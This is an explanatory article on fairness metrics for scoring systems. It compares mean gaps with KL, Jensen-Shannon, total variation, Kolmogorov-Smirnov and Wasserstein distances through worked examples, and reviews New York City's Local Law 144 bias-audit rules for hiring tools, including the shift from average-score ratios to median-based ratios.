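# Comparing whole score distributions across demographic groups: KL divergence and related measures versus mean-gap fairness metrics

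## Mean gaps and distances between score distributions

Many organisations use software to score people. Lenders score applicants on how likely they are to repay, employers score résumés, and some courts in the United States score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. An auditor who checks such a system for bias compares the scores of demographic groups, such as women and men, usually by subtracting one group's average score from the other's. The alternative is to compare the groups' whole score distributions, using a measure such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or the Wasserstein distance.

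Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* that most earlier work measured disparity as the difference or ratio of two averages, while a smaller but growing number of methods aim for equality of the whole distributions. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) calls these two kinds of criteria expectation-based and distribution-based, and allows either to hold exactly or within a tolerance. The tolerance is much easier to set for averages, because people who use a hundred-point score can interpret a gap of three points but usually not a divergence of 0.03.

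### What an average leaves out

A score distribution shows how often a system gives each possible score to members of one group. The mean gap is the difference between two groups' average scores or, if the system outputs only yes or no, the difference between their shares of positive decisions.

For a yes/no decision the average leaves nothing out. Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the average is simply the share of approvals. A group with an average of 0.3 has 30% approvals and 70% refusals, and no other arrangement gives that average. The fairness criterion called demographic parity makes use of this. It requires decisions to be statistically independent of group membership, which for a decision $\hat Y$ and two groups $a$ and $b$ comes to

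$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid b).$$

A score from 1 to 5 has more room. Five shares that must add up to 100% leave four free to vary, and the average fixes only one combination of the four. Take two groups with these scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Group B | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

Both averages are exactly 3, so the mean gap is zero. But group A bunches in the middle, while 60% of group B sits at the two ends. Whether that matters depends on what the organisation does with the scores. Suppose it sets a cut-off and selects everyone who reaches it:

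| Cut-off | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| 3 or more | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
| 4 or more | 30% | 45% | −15 points |
| 5 only | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

An employer who interviews only people who score 5 selects 30% of group B and 10% of group A. A landlord who rejects only people who score 1 accepts 90% of group A and 70% of group B. The selection gap, the difference between the groups in the share of people selected, is 20 points in both cases, but it favors group B in the first and group A in the second.

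The pattern in this example is general, though real data are less tidy. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied a model in which two groups have the same bell-shaped distribution of true quality, and the decision maker sees an estimate that is right on average but noisier for one group. When the decision maker selects the candidates with the highest estimates, the group with noisier estimates has the higher selection rate if fewer than half of all candidates get in, and the lower rate if more than half do. The rates are equal only when exactly half get in.

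Engineers who know the limits of equal averages often settle for them anyway. According to *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019), developers constrain the average score because a constraint on decisions is hard to build into training. The paper also points out that parity at one cut-off does not guarantee parity at another, and that only equality of the whole score distributions, which it calls strong demographic parity, covers all cut-offs. In an experiment in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), a training penalty pulled together the groups' mean scores among people with the same true outcome. It did not reliably narrow the gap in error rates between the groups, which was between 0.05 and 0.08 with the penalty and 0.055 without it, because the shape of the distributions beyond the mean had not changed.

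Comparing the variance of the scores as well as their mean reveals more differences between groups, but not all of them. *mFARM* (2025), an audit suite for clinical decision support, has separate tests for the mean and for the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). The variance test would flag groups A and B, whose variances are 1.2 and 2.7. Neither test would distinguish group A from a group C in which 15% of people score 1, 70% score 3 and 15% score 5. Groups A and C have the same mean and variance, but 30% of group A score 4 or more, compared with 15% of group C.

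Many fairness criteria compare one average per group, either of the score itself or of some function of it, such as whether a person passed the cut-off. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that for any finite list of such criteria, there are groups that satisfy the whole list but still have different score distributions. If two groups have equal selection rates at every possible cut-off, however, their score distributions are the same. Checking this takes four comparisons on a five-point scale, but a continuous score has infinitely many cut-offs, which is a good practical reason to want one number that covers them all.

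### Scores within groups and groups within a list

Audits use the same formulas for two different comparisons. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi (2020) distinguish them in *LiFT*, which describes LinkedIn's fairness toolkit. The first compares the distributions of labels or scores that each group receives. The second measures what they call representativeness by comparing the distribution of groups in a dataset with a chosen target distribution.

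The divergence between two groups' outcomes can be zero even when the divergence between the list of selected people and a target is not. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 10% of each. Decisions are independent of sex, so the divergence between the men's and women's outcomes is zero. The list contains 80 men and 20 women, and its KL divergence from a target of equal shares is 0.22. To reduce that to zero with a list of the same length, the employer would have to select 50 men and 50 women, which means selecting women at four times the rate of men. Against a target of 80% men and 20% women, the original list already has a divergence of zero.

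A reader can learn very little from an audit that reports "a KL divergence of 0.22" without knowing whether the distribution is over scores or groups and what the auditor compared it with. Two of the measures below, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein, also depend on the order of the values. They suit scores, since a 5 is further from a 1 than from a 4, but have no natural meaning for a mix of groups, which have no order.

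### Five measures

The distributions $P$ and $Q$ give the score $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$. Their cumulative curves, $F$ and $G$, give the share of each group with a score of $t$ or less.

#### KL divergence

$$KL(P \| Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each score's probability under the first distribution and its probability under the second, weighting each score by its probability under the first. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, which makes the number about 1.44 times as large.

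KL is different in each direction. Amazon Web Services' *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)*, a documentation page for the bias-detection tool SageMaker Clarify (now closed to new customers), gives an example with loans. One group of applicants has an approval rate of 80% and the other a rate of 30%:

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} = 0.53$$

Put the other group first and the sum becomes

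$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} = 0.58.$$

The two numbers are equally correct, but they are averages over different people, so an audit has to state which group came first. KL divergence also doesn't track the mean gap, even for yes/no decisions. Approval rates of 55% and 5% are also 50 points apart, and their KL divergence, with the 55% group first, is 0.98. This value is calculated from the two approval rates alone, so it adds no information to them.

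For the five-point example, KL(A‖B) is 0.45 and KL(B‖A) is 0.43. These similar totals come from different parts of the scale. In KL(A‖B), the middle score contributes +0.55, because 40% of A and only 10% of B received it, and the two end scores together contribute −0.22. In KL(B‖A), the end scores contribute +0.66 and the middle score contributes −0.14. KL is most sensitive to scores that are common in the first group and rare in the second, and it is infinite if the second group never receives a score that the first sometimes does. Group C has no 2s or 4s, so KL(A‖C) is infinite, while KL(C‖A) is 0.51.

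#### Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12 KL(P \| M) + \tfrac12 KL(Q \| M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P+Q)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a modified version of KL that fixes this failure. The auditor computes the KL divergence of each group's distribution from the average of the two, which is above zero wherever either group has scores, and takes the mean of the two results. The result is the same in either direction and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. It is 0.10 for groups A and B, and 0.16 for A and C, where KL failed. Jensen-Shannon is sensitive to much the same differences as KL, but a score that only one group receives adds a limited amount to it. Some software returns the square root instead, which would give 0.32 rather than 0.10 for A and B.

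#### Total variation distance

$$TV(P,Q) = \max_S |P(S) - Q(S)| = \tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $S$ is any set of scores. For groups A and B, the set with the largest difference is {2, 3, 4}, which holds 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so the distance is 0.40. Total variation depends on the total share of people by which the distributions differ, regardless of how that share is spread over the scores. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an example in which two distributions have the same total variation distance from a uniform distribution over ten values but different KL divergences from it. The first distribution puts 60% on one value and 10% on each of four others, and its KL divergence is 1.075. The second puts 20% on each of five values, and its KL divergence is 0.693. The total variation distance is 0.5 for both.

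#### Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

$$KS(P,Q) = \max_t |F(t) - G(t)|$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical distance between the two groups' cumulative curves. A group's share above a cut-off is one minus its cumulative share, so this distance is also the largest selection gap that any single cut-off can produce. In the five-point example it is 0.20, as the table of cut-offs shows. The distance depends only on the cut-off with the largest gap.

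#### Wasserstein distance

$$W(P,Q) = \int |F(t) - G(t)|\,dt$$

Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe the Wasserstein distance as the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where the effort of moving a share of people is that share times the distance moved. Turning group A into group B means moving 5% of people from 2 to 1 and 15% from 3 to 1, then 5% from 4 to 5 and 15% from 3 to 5. Each side takes 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.35, so the total is 0.70 points per person. Because the measure depends on how far apart the scores lie, moving people from 1 to 5 counts four times as much as moving the same share from 4 to 5.

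| Measure | Groups A and B | Possible values on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| KL(A‖B), KL(B‖A) | 0.45, 0.43 | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.10 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0 to 1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.20 | 0 to 1 |
| Wasserstein | 0.70 | 0 to 4 |

All these figures treat the shares as exactly known; in a real sample, chance alone pushes every distance above zero.

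The measures differ mainly in whether they depend on the order of the scores. In the example, swapping the labels 3 and 5 in both groups gives the top score to 40% of group A and 10% of group B. KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation do not change, because they do not depend on order. Group A now averages 3.6 and group B 2.6, so the mean gap rises from 0 to 1 point. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance rises to 0.35 and the Wasserstein distance to 1.00. This insensitivity to order is a serious weakness of KL and related measures when scores decide who gets a loan.

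The choice between the two measures that depend on order, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov-Smirnov, is less clear. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), writing at the lender Discover Financial Services, argue for Wasserstein in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. They think a good measure should change gradually when scores shift slightly, and should also change when the scale is stretched. Kolmogorov-Smirnov does neither. For example, it reaches its maximum of 1 if everyone in one group has an income of 50,000 and everyone in the other has 50,001. Their case is strong for incomes or prices but weaker for ratings, because nobody knows whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. If the organisation only ranks people and takes the top of the list, stretching the scale changes the Wasserstein distance but not who is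 selected, so it is an advantage that Kolmogorov-Smirnov stays the same.

### When the whole distribution adds information

The relation between the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance is exact, and the table of cut-offs contains it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group's average equals 1 plus the shares of the group that reach 2, 3, 4 and 5. For group A that is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 3. The mean gap is therefore the sum of the selection gaps over all cut-offs with their signs: 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the same gaps without their signs, 0.70. For continuous scores an integral replaces the sum:

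$$\text{mean gap} = \int \big(G(t) - F(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad W = \int |G(t) - F(t)|\,dt$$

The Wasserstein distance is therefore never smaller than the size of the mean gap. The two are equal when the cumulative curves do not cross, meaning that the same group is ahead or level at every cut-off. In the version with swapped labels, group A leads everywhere, and both numbers are 1.00. Panaretos and Zemel give a formula that also implies this inequality. It defines the Wasserstein distance as the largest difference in averages over all functions of the score that never change faster than the score itself, and the score is one of those functions.

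Miroshnikov and colleagues turn this into an audit tool. They split the Wasserstein distance into the part from cut-offs that favour one group and the part from cut-offs that favour the other. The parts add up to the distance, and their difference is the mean gap. For groups A and B, both parts are 0.35, so the mean gap is zero. An auditor who reports both parts does not need to report the mean gap separately, and can see whether a small gap reflects similar scores or two disparities that cancel. This is useful in practice because lenders usually assess a credit model for fairness before anyone has chosen the cut-off.

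The distribution is worth examining even when the curves do not cross. In the swapped example, the selection gap is 15 points at a cut-off of 3 and 35 points at a cut-off of 4. Neither the mean gap nor the Wasserstein distance shows which gap applicants will face.

For KL the clearest results concern normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. If the two groups have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then

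$$KL(P_1 \| P_2) = \ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2} - \frac12 .$$

With equal spread, $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = \sigma$, the logarithm vanishes and what remains is

$$KL = \frac12 \left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

half the square of the standardized mean gap (the gap in units of standard deviation). The factor of one half is easy to lose, and it is missing from the equal-variance formula in Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*. In this situation KL adds nothing to the mean gap, and it throws away the sign. It also makes modest gaps look tiny. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.125 and a gap of a fifth gives 0.02. A developer who halves the mean gap can truthfully announce a 75% cut in divergence.

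The formula is most useful when the groups' spreads differ. The table below compares a group with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to two others. One has the same spread and a mean half a standard deviation higher. The other has the same mean and one and a half times the spread.

| | Baseline group | Higher average | Wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap from baseline | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| KL, baseline group first | – | 0.13 | 0.13 |
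| Share above a cut-off of 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Share above a cut-off of −1 | 84% | 93% | 75% |

The mean gap does not capture the wider spread at all, although the group with that spread passes the high cut-off at four times the baseline rate. This is the argument for KL. But KL is the same for both groups, even though one is ahead at every cut-off and the other only at the high ones. The version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances, which Charpentier and colleagues use, also fails to distinguish them. For normal distributions, its square is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, which is 0.5 for both groups. An auditor can use a distance to detect a difference, but then has to look at the curves to see what it is.

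Groups A and B also have standard deviations in a ratio of 1 to 1.5. Normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations would have KL divergences of 0.13 and 0.22, well below the 0.45 and 0.43 in the example. Much of the divergence between A and B therefore comes from the U-shape of B's scores, which the mean and variance don't capture.

A small KL divergence does carry a guarantee. Pinsker's inequality, which Gibbs and Su credit to Solomon Kullback, limits total variation in terms of KL measured in nats:

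$$TV(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 KL(P \| Q)}$$

The selection gap at any cut-off cannot exceed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which in turn cannot exceed total variation. Because KL bounds total variation, it also bounds the selection gap at every cut-off. For groups A and B, this bound is 0.47, and the largest actual gap is 0.20. A small selection gap does not bound KL, however. If 1% of one group receives a score that the other group never gets, KL is infinite, but the selection gap may be only one percentage point.

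The guarantee is also weaker than it looks for selective decisions, because it limits the difference between selection rates but not their ratio. Suppose 5% of one group and 10% of another pass a cut-off, and the score distributions differ in no other way. The first group's selection rate is half the second's, far below the 80% minimum in the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline. Yet the KL divergence is about 0.02 in either direction, which most readers would take to mean that the distributions are nearly identical.

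For some uses of a score, the average is what matters. In insurance, for example, the total a group pays depends only on its average premium. In motor insurance data, Charpentier and colleagues found an average predicted chance of a claim of 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. Raising every woman's figure by nearly 6% and lowering every man's by 3% makes the averages equal. They consider this too simple because it ignores the remaining differences between the two distributions. Rescaling is enough if the aim is for men and women as groups to pay the same on average, but not if a woman and a man who hold the same rank within their own groups should pay the same price.

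### Direction, harm and cause

Jensen-Shannon, total variation, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein are symmetric, so they cannot show which group the system favours. KL cannot show this either, because although its two directions differ, the order of the groups in the formula has no connection with advantage. If approvals and refusals are swapped in Amazon's example, the first group's approval rate falls from 80% to 20% and the second's rises from 30% to 70%. The first group is now disfavoured, but KL is still 0.53.

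Charpentier and colleagues mention proposals to give total variation a direction by dropping the absolute value from its definition. This doesn't change the result when all sets of scores are considered, because a surplus in one set is matched by an equal deficit in the remaining scores. Group A's share of scores 2 to 4 is 40 percentage points higher than group B's, so its share of scores 1 and 5 is 40 points lower. The measure gains a direction only if the auditor restricts the comparison to sets of the form "everyone above this cut-off", as Miroshnikov and colleagues do, and also states whether high scores are good for the person.

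Harm is a separate matter again. A distance covers the whole scale, while a decision usually turns on a narrow stretch of it, and two groups may differ widely among people whom no plausible cut-off would affect. The opposite error is possible too, since a distance of zero is compatible with unfair treatment. Ghassemi and colleagues give an invented loan example:

| Income level | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
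|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Men and women have the same overall approval rate, so the mean gap and every divergence between their decision distributions are zero. But at each level of income, men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher. The overall rates match only because the women who applied had much higher incomes. If applicants with the same income are equally good risks, the lender is discriminating against women, and no comparison of the overall distributions could reveal it.

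A distance between score distributions also does not show why they differ. Emelianov and colleagues mention two sources of unequal spread. Members of one group may vary more on a given test, or assessors may have less experience with one group and judge it less precisely. The score distributions could look identical in both cases, but the remedies differ. In their model, the extra spread is entirely error, and selecting equal shares of both groups raises the average quality of those selected. If the extra spread were real variation in ability, the same policy would lower average quality.

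Different base rates, meaning different shares of each group that truly have the outcome being predicted, are another ordinary cause. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ and people with equal scores have the outcome equally often in both groups, the score distributions must differ. If every score matches the true chance of the outcome in either group, so that 0.4 means a 40% chance, each group's average score equals its base rate, and unequal base rates produce unequal averages. An accurate score will then have different distributions in the two groups, and an auditor needs outcome data to distinguish it from a biased one.

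## Hiring tools in New York City: from comparing means to comparing medians

Employers can observe job performance only for the applicants they hire, and New York City's law on hiring software does not require performance data. Auditors compare how the software scores or selects different groups. The city's first draft of the rules used each group's average score, but the final version uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

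### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

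*Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, but points out that the audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the detailed requirements. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the group with the highest one gives the group's impact ratio. In the department's worked example, 48% of men and 47% of women move forward, so women have an impact ratio of 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian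 women.

Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. Most readers of these audits apply the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as initial evidence of disparate impact. Two public comments on the first draft, posted on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) page, warn against relying on this threshold. Jiahao Chen, who owns an algorithm-auditing firm, wrote that a California commission chose 80% in 1971 as a compromise between advocates of 70% and 90%, and that federal courts have found the figure neither necessary nor sufficient to establish discrimination. Fred Oswald of Rice University noted that the rule is much stricter when few people are selected. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% violate it, although they differ by only half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% do not.

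The department set July 5, 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, where the public can also report employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public report up to early November 2024 and found only 44, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. A missing audit is not necessarily a violation, because the final rule exempts a tool if the employer considers other criteria, gives at least one of them as much weight as the tool's output, and does not use that output to overrule other conclusions.

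In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticized how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. Among 32 companies, the state's auditors found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

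It now has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November advice to clients, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### From average scores to the median

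Many tools do not select anyone. They give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide who moves forward. For these tools, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), published in September of that year, defined the impact ratio by analogy with selection rates:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{average score of the group}}{\text{average score of the highest-scoring group}}$$

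The department illustrated this with invented scores for "culture fit". Hispanic women averaged 47 and white men 86, which gave Hispanic women a ratio of 0.55.

The analogy fails because a selection rate has a natural zero and most scores do not. A rate of zero means that nobody got through, but a culture-fit score of zero is just the point at which the vendor started the scale. If the vendor adds the same number of points to every candidate's score, the order of the candidates stays the same, and so does the set of people an employer would pick from the top. The ratio changes anyway:

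| Points added to every score | Hispanic women's average | White men's average | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 86 | 39 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 147 | 186 | 39 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 247 | 286 | 39 | 0.86 |

Adding enough points to every score makes any gap in averages pass the four-fifths rule. This can happen without any intent by the vendor, since many tests have scales that start well above zero. The ratio of averages is lenient even on a scale from 0 to 100. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 10 and averages of 50 and 60, the ratio is 0.83, which passes. But an employer who takes everyone above 55 selects 31% of one group and 69% of the other, a ratio of 0.45.

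The commenters raised different problems. Holistic AI, an auditing company, wrote that an average is uninformative when a few scores are extreme or when the scores form two separate clusters, and suggested looking at the distribution. The New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that a tool might show disparate impact at one cut-off and none at another. In December 2022 the department published a second draft, also titled *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), which dropped the averages. It introduced a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and a new ratio:

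$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{scoring rate of the group}}{\text{scoring rate of the highest-scoring group}}$$

The final rule of April 2023 kept this formula. In the department's revised culture-fit example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so women's ratio is 0.82.

The department wrote that issues in the comments had led it to revise the calculation for scores, but it did not name the issues. It described the calculations in all three versions as consistent with the federal guidelines on employee selection, so consistency cannot be the reason for preferring the last formula to the first. But the new formula is clearly better because it depends only on the order of the candidates. Adding points to every score or stretching the scale has no effect, and a few extreme scores hardly matter. In effect, the auditor treats the top half of all candidates as selected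 and then calculates ordinary selection rates.

On a coarse scale, however, the result can depend on whether the definition counts scores above the median or scores at or above it. Suppose groups A and B from the five-point example in the previous section are equally large. The overall median is 3, a score that a quarter of all candidates share. The share above the median is 30% in group A and 45% in group B, which gives group A a ratio of 0.67. The share at or above the median is 70% in group A and 55% in group B, which gives group B a ratio of 0.79. Under the four-fifths rule, the first definition shows a disadvantage for group A and the second shows one for group B. The city's rule uses "above", so an audit of these scores would report a disadvantage for group A even if the employer interviewed everyone who scored 3 or more.

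### The ratio at every cut-off

A continuous score mostly avoids ties, but the median is still only one of many possible cut-offs. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that, for this reason, neither of the city's formulas can reliably detect bias. All of them worked at Holistic AI, which sells audits and had raised the issue in its comment. They therefore had a commercial interest, but their argument is easy to check.

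In their simplest example, two groups have bell-shaped scores centered on 50. The standard deviation is 10 − δ in group *a* and 10 + δ in group *b*. Both of the city's ratios equal 1 whatever the value of δ, because the means and medians always match. With δ = 4 the standard deviations are 6 and 14, and the selection rates are as follows:

| Cut-off | Share of *a* selected | Share of *b* selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
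|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.96% | 92% | 0.92 |
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.04% | 8% | 0.01 |

The median test corresponds to the middle row, the only row where the groups do equally well. An employer who sets the cut-off at 70 selects almost nobody from group *a*.

Filippi and colleagues plot the whole pattern as a curve. The horizontal axis is the share *p* of all candidates who fail, from 0 (everyone passes) to 1 (nobody does). The height of the curve for group *i* is its impact ratio at that cut-off:

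$$R_i(p) = \frac{\text{selection rate of group } i \text{ at } p}{\text{highest selection rate of any group at } p}$$

If the groups have identical score distributions, the curve stays at 1 until the last candidate fails. The city's test for scores is the curve's height at *p* = 0.5. Because the curve is plotted against the share who fail rather than the score, the vendor's choice of scale makes no difference, which is also the main advantage of the median test.

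To turn the curve into a number, they propose two measures. One is the area under the curve, which is the average impact ratio over all cut-offs:

$$\text{area}_i = \int_0^1 R_i(p)\,dp$$

The other measure is the share of cut-offs (values of *p*) at which the group passes the four-fifths rule, $R_i(p) \ge 0.8$. Both measures equal 1 if the distributions are identical. The researchers tentatively use 0.8 as the pass mark for both, while acknowledging that there is no perfect way to choose one. Each measure is calculated for a particular group, so an auditor can see which group is behind, which KL divergence and Wasserstein distance do not show.

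When groups *a* and *b* are equally large and have standard deviations of 6 and 14, group *a* has an area of about 0.74 and passes at 61% of cut-offs, while group *b* has an area of 0.93 and passes at 87%. Both measures flag only group *a*. However, the gaps in the table are symmetrical in percentage points, with group *a* 19 points behind at a cut-off of 60 and group *b* behind by the same amount at 40. The Wasserstein distance, split by direction as Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest, gives 3.2 score points against each group.

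The difference comes from the problem Oswald raised with the four-fifths rule. A 19-point gap is a large fraction of a 24% selection rate but a small fraction of a 95% rate, so any average of these ratios depends mostly on the strict cut-offs. An auditor may want this, since losing most of your group's chances at a scarce job is worse than losing a fifth of them. But a group whose members fail a lenient screen five times as often as others (24% against 5%, at a cut-off of 40) also has a reasonable complaint, which the area measure largely does not reflect. The share of passing cut-offs is somewhat better here. When the groups' spreads differ more, this share falls below 0.8 for both groups.

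In another of their examples, the lower halves of the two groups have nearly the same scores, but one group's upper half clusters around 70 and the other's around 80. The ratio is close to 1 at the median and drops sharply at higher cutoffs. An employer who selects the top half would see almost no disparity, while one who selects the top tenth would see a severe one.

### Ten models with a cut-off of 50

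Filippi and colleagues also had data from a recruitment company that scored candidates from 0 to 100. They dropped candidates with missing information, which left 77,460. The company had trained ten scoring models and used a cut-off of 50, so the researchers could compare the median test with the ratio at that cut-off. For each model, they checked by sex and by ethnicity, 20 settings in all, whether the two ratios fell on the same side of 0.8 for every group. They expected little difference, because the median equals the cut-off when scores are spread symmetrically around 50.

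The two tests disagreed in four settings, all of them comparisons by ethnicity. In three, a group was below 0.8 at the actual cut-off and the median test missed it. The largest miss concerned candidates of two or more ethnicities under the model called predictor 3. Asian candidates had the highest average and the highest selection rate, so all the ratios compare other groups with them:

| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | Black |
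|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means (first draft) | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Ratio at the median (final rule) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Ratio at the actual cut-off of 50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Area under the curve | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Share of cut-offs that pass | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Candidates of two or more ethnicities passed the cut-off at three quarters of the rate of Asian candidates. Both of the city's formulas would have passed the model for this group. The area under the curve, at 0.83, would have passed it too, although it covers the whole distribution and its inventors designed it to catch what the median test misses. The area averages the ratio over every possible cut-off, including very lenient ones at which nearly everyone passes and the ratio must be close to 1. Those cut-offs offset the low ratio at the cut-off the company used. The same happened with predictor 5, where this group had a ratio of 0.78 at the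 cut-off and an area of 0.84.

The study prints results for five ethnic groups in each of the four settings, or 20 results altogether. In four of them the ratio at the actual cut-off was below 0.8. Counting how often each measure fell below 0.8 gives a rough scorecard:

| Measure | Flagged, of the 4 groups that failed at the actual cut-off | Flagged, of the 16 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 0 | 0 |
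| Ratio at the median | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | 2 | 0 |
| Share of cut-offs that pass | 4 | 3 |

The ratio of means never flagged any group, as expected, because it depends on an arbitrary zero. If only the cut-off of 50 matters, the share of cut-offs at which a group passes the four-fifths rule caught every real failure but also raised three false alarms. For example, under predictor 2, Asian candidates passed at only half of all cut-offs, but their ratio at 50 was 0.91, above the required 0.8.

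These four settings make the median test look less accurate than it is, because Filippi and colleagues picked them because its results differed from those at the actual cut-off. In the other 16 settings, it gave the right answer for every group. One of its three misses was also trivial, since Black candidates under predictor 1 had a ratio of 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off. The other two misses were substantial. Two in 20 settings, all from a single company, are enough to show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how common it is.

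Filippi and colleagues concede that if the auditor knows which cut-off the employer will use, testing the decisions at that cut-off is better than summarizing the scores. They recommend whole-distribution measures when the cut-off is undecided or there is none. Their formulas also let an auditor give more weight to some values of *p* than to others, for instance by counting only the range in which a cut-off might plausibly fall. They use equal weights throughout the paper for simplicity, but expect a good choice of weights to improve both measures drastically. In the company's case, all the weight belongs at the cut-off of 50, and the area measure then becomes the ordinary impact ratio, 0.75.

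The city's rule requires this same ratio for tools that select candidates. An auditor would have had to report 0.75 if the company had presented the model and its cut-off as one tool with the outputs "pass" and "fail", but could have reported 0.85 if the company had presented the model as a tool that only issues scores. The rule is unclear about which description is right when an employer applies a fixed cut-off to a vendor's scores, and this ambiguity probably matters more in practice than the choice between the median and the area under a curve.

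### The case for a single ratio

The department had good reasons to want something simple. An auditor can calculate the median ratio in a spreadsheet from scores and groups. Job applicants can understand without training in statistics that one group reached the top half 82% as often as another. The ratio also shows which group is behind. Fixing the cut-off at the median prevents vendors from choosing a flattering one for the audit, and it allows a vendor that sells one tool to hundreds of employers to report a single set of figures. The Mayor's Office of Operations, which reviews new rules, certified that the first draft minimized compliance costs. A requirement to estimate whole distributions for 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity would have been harder to defend on that ground.

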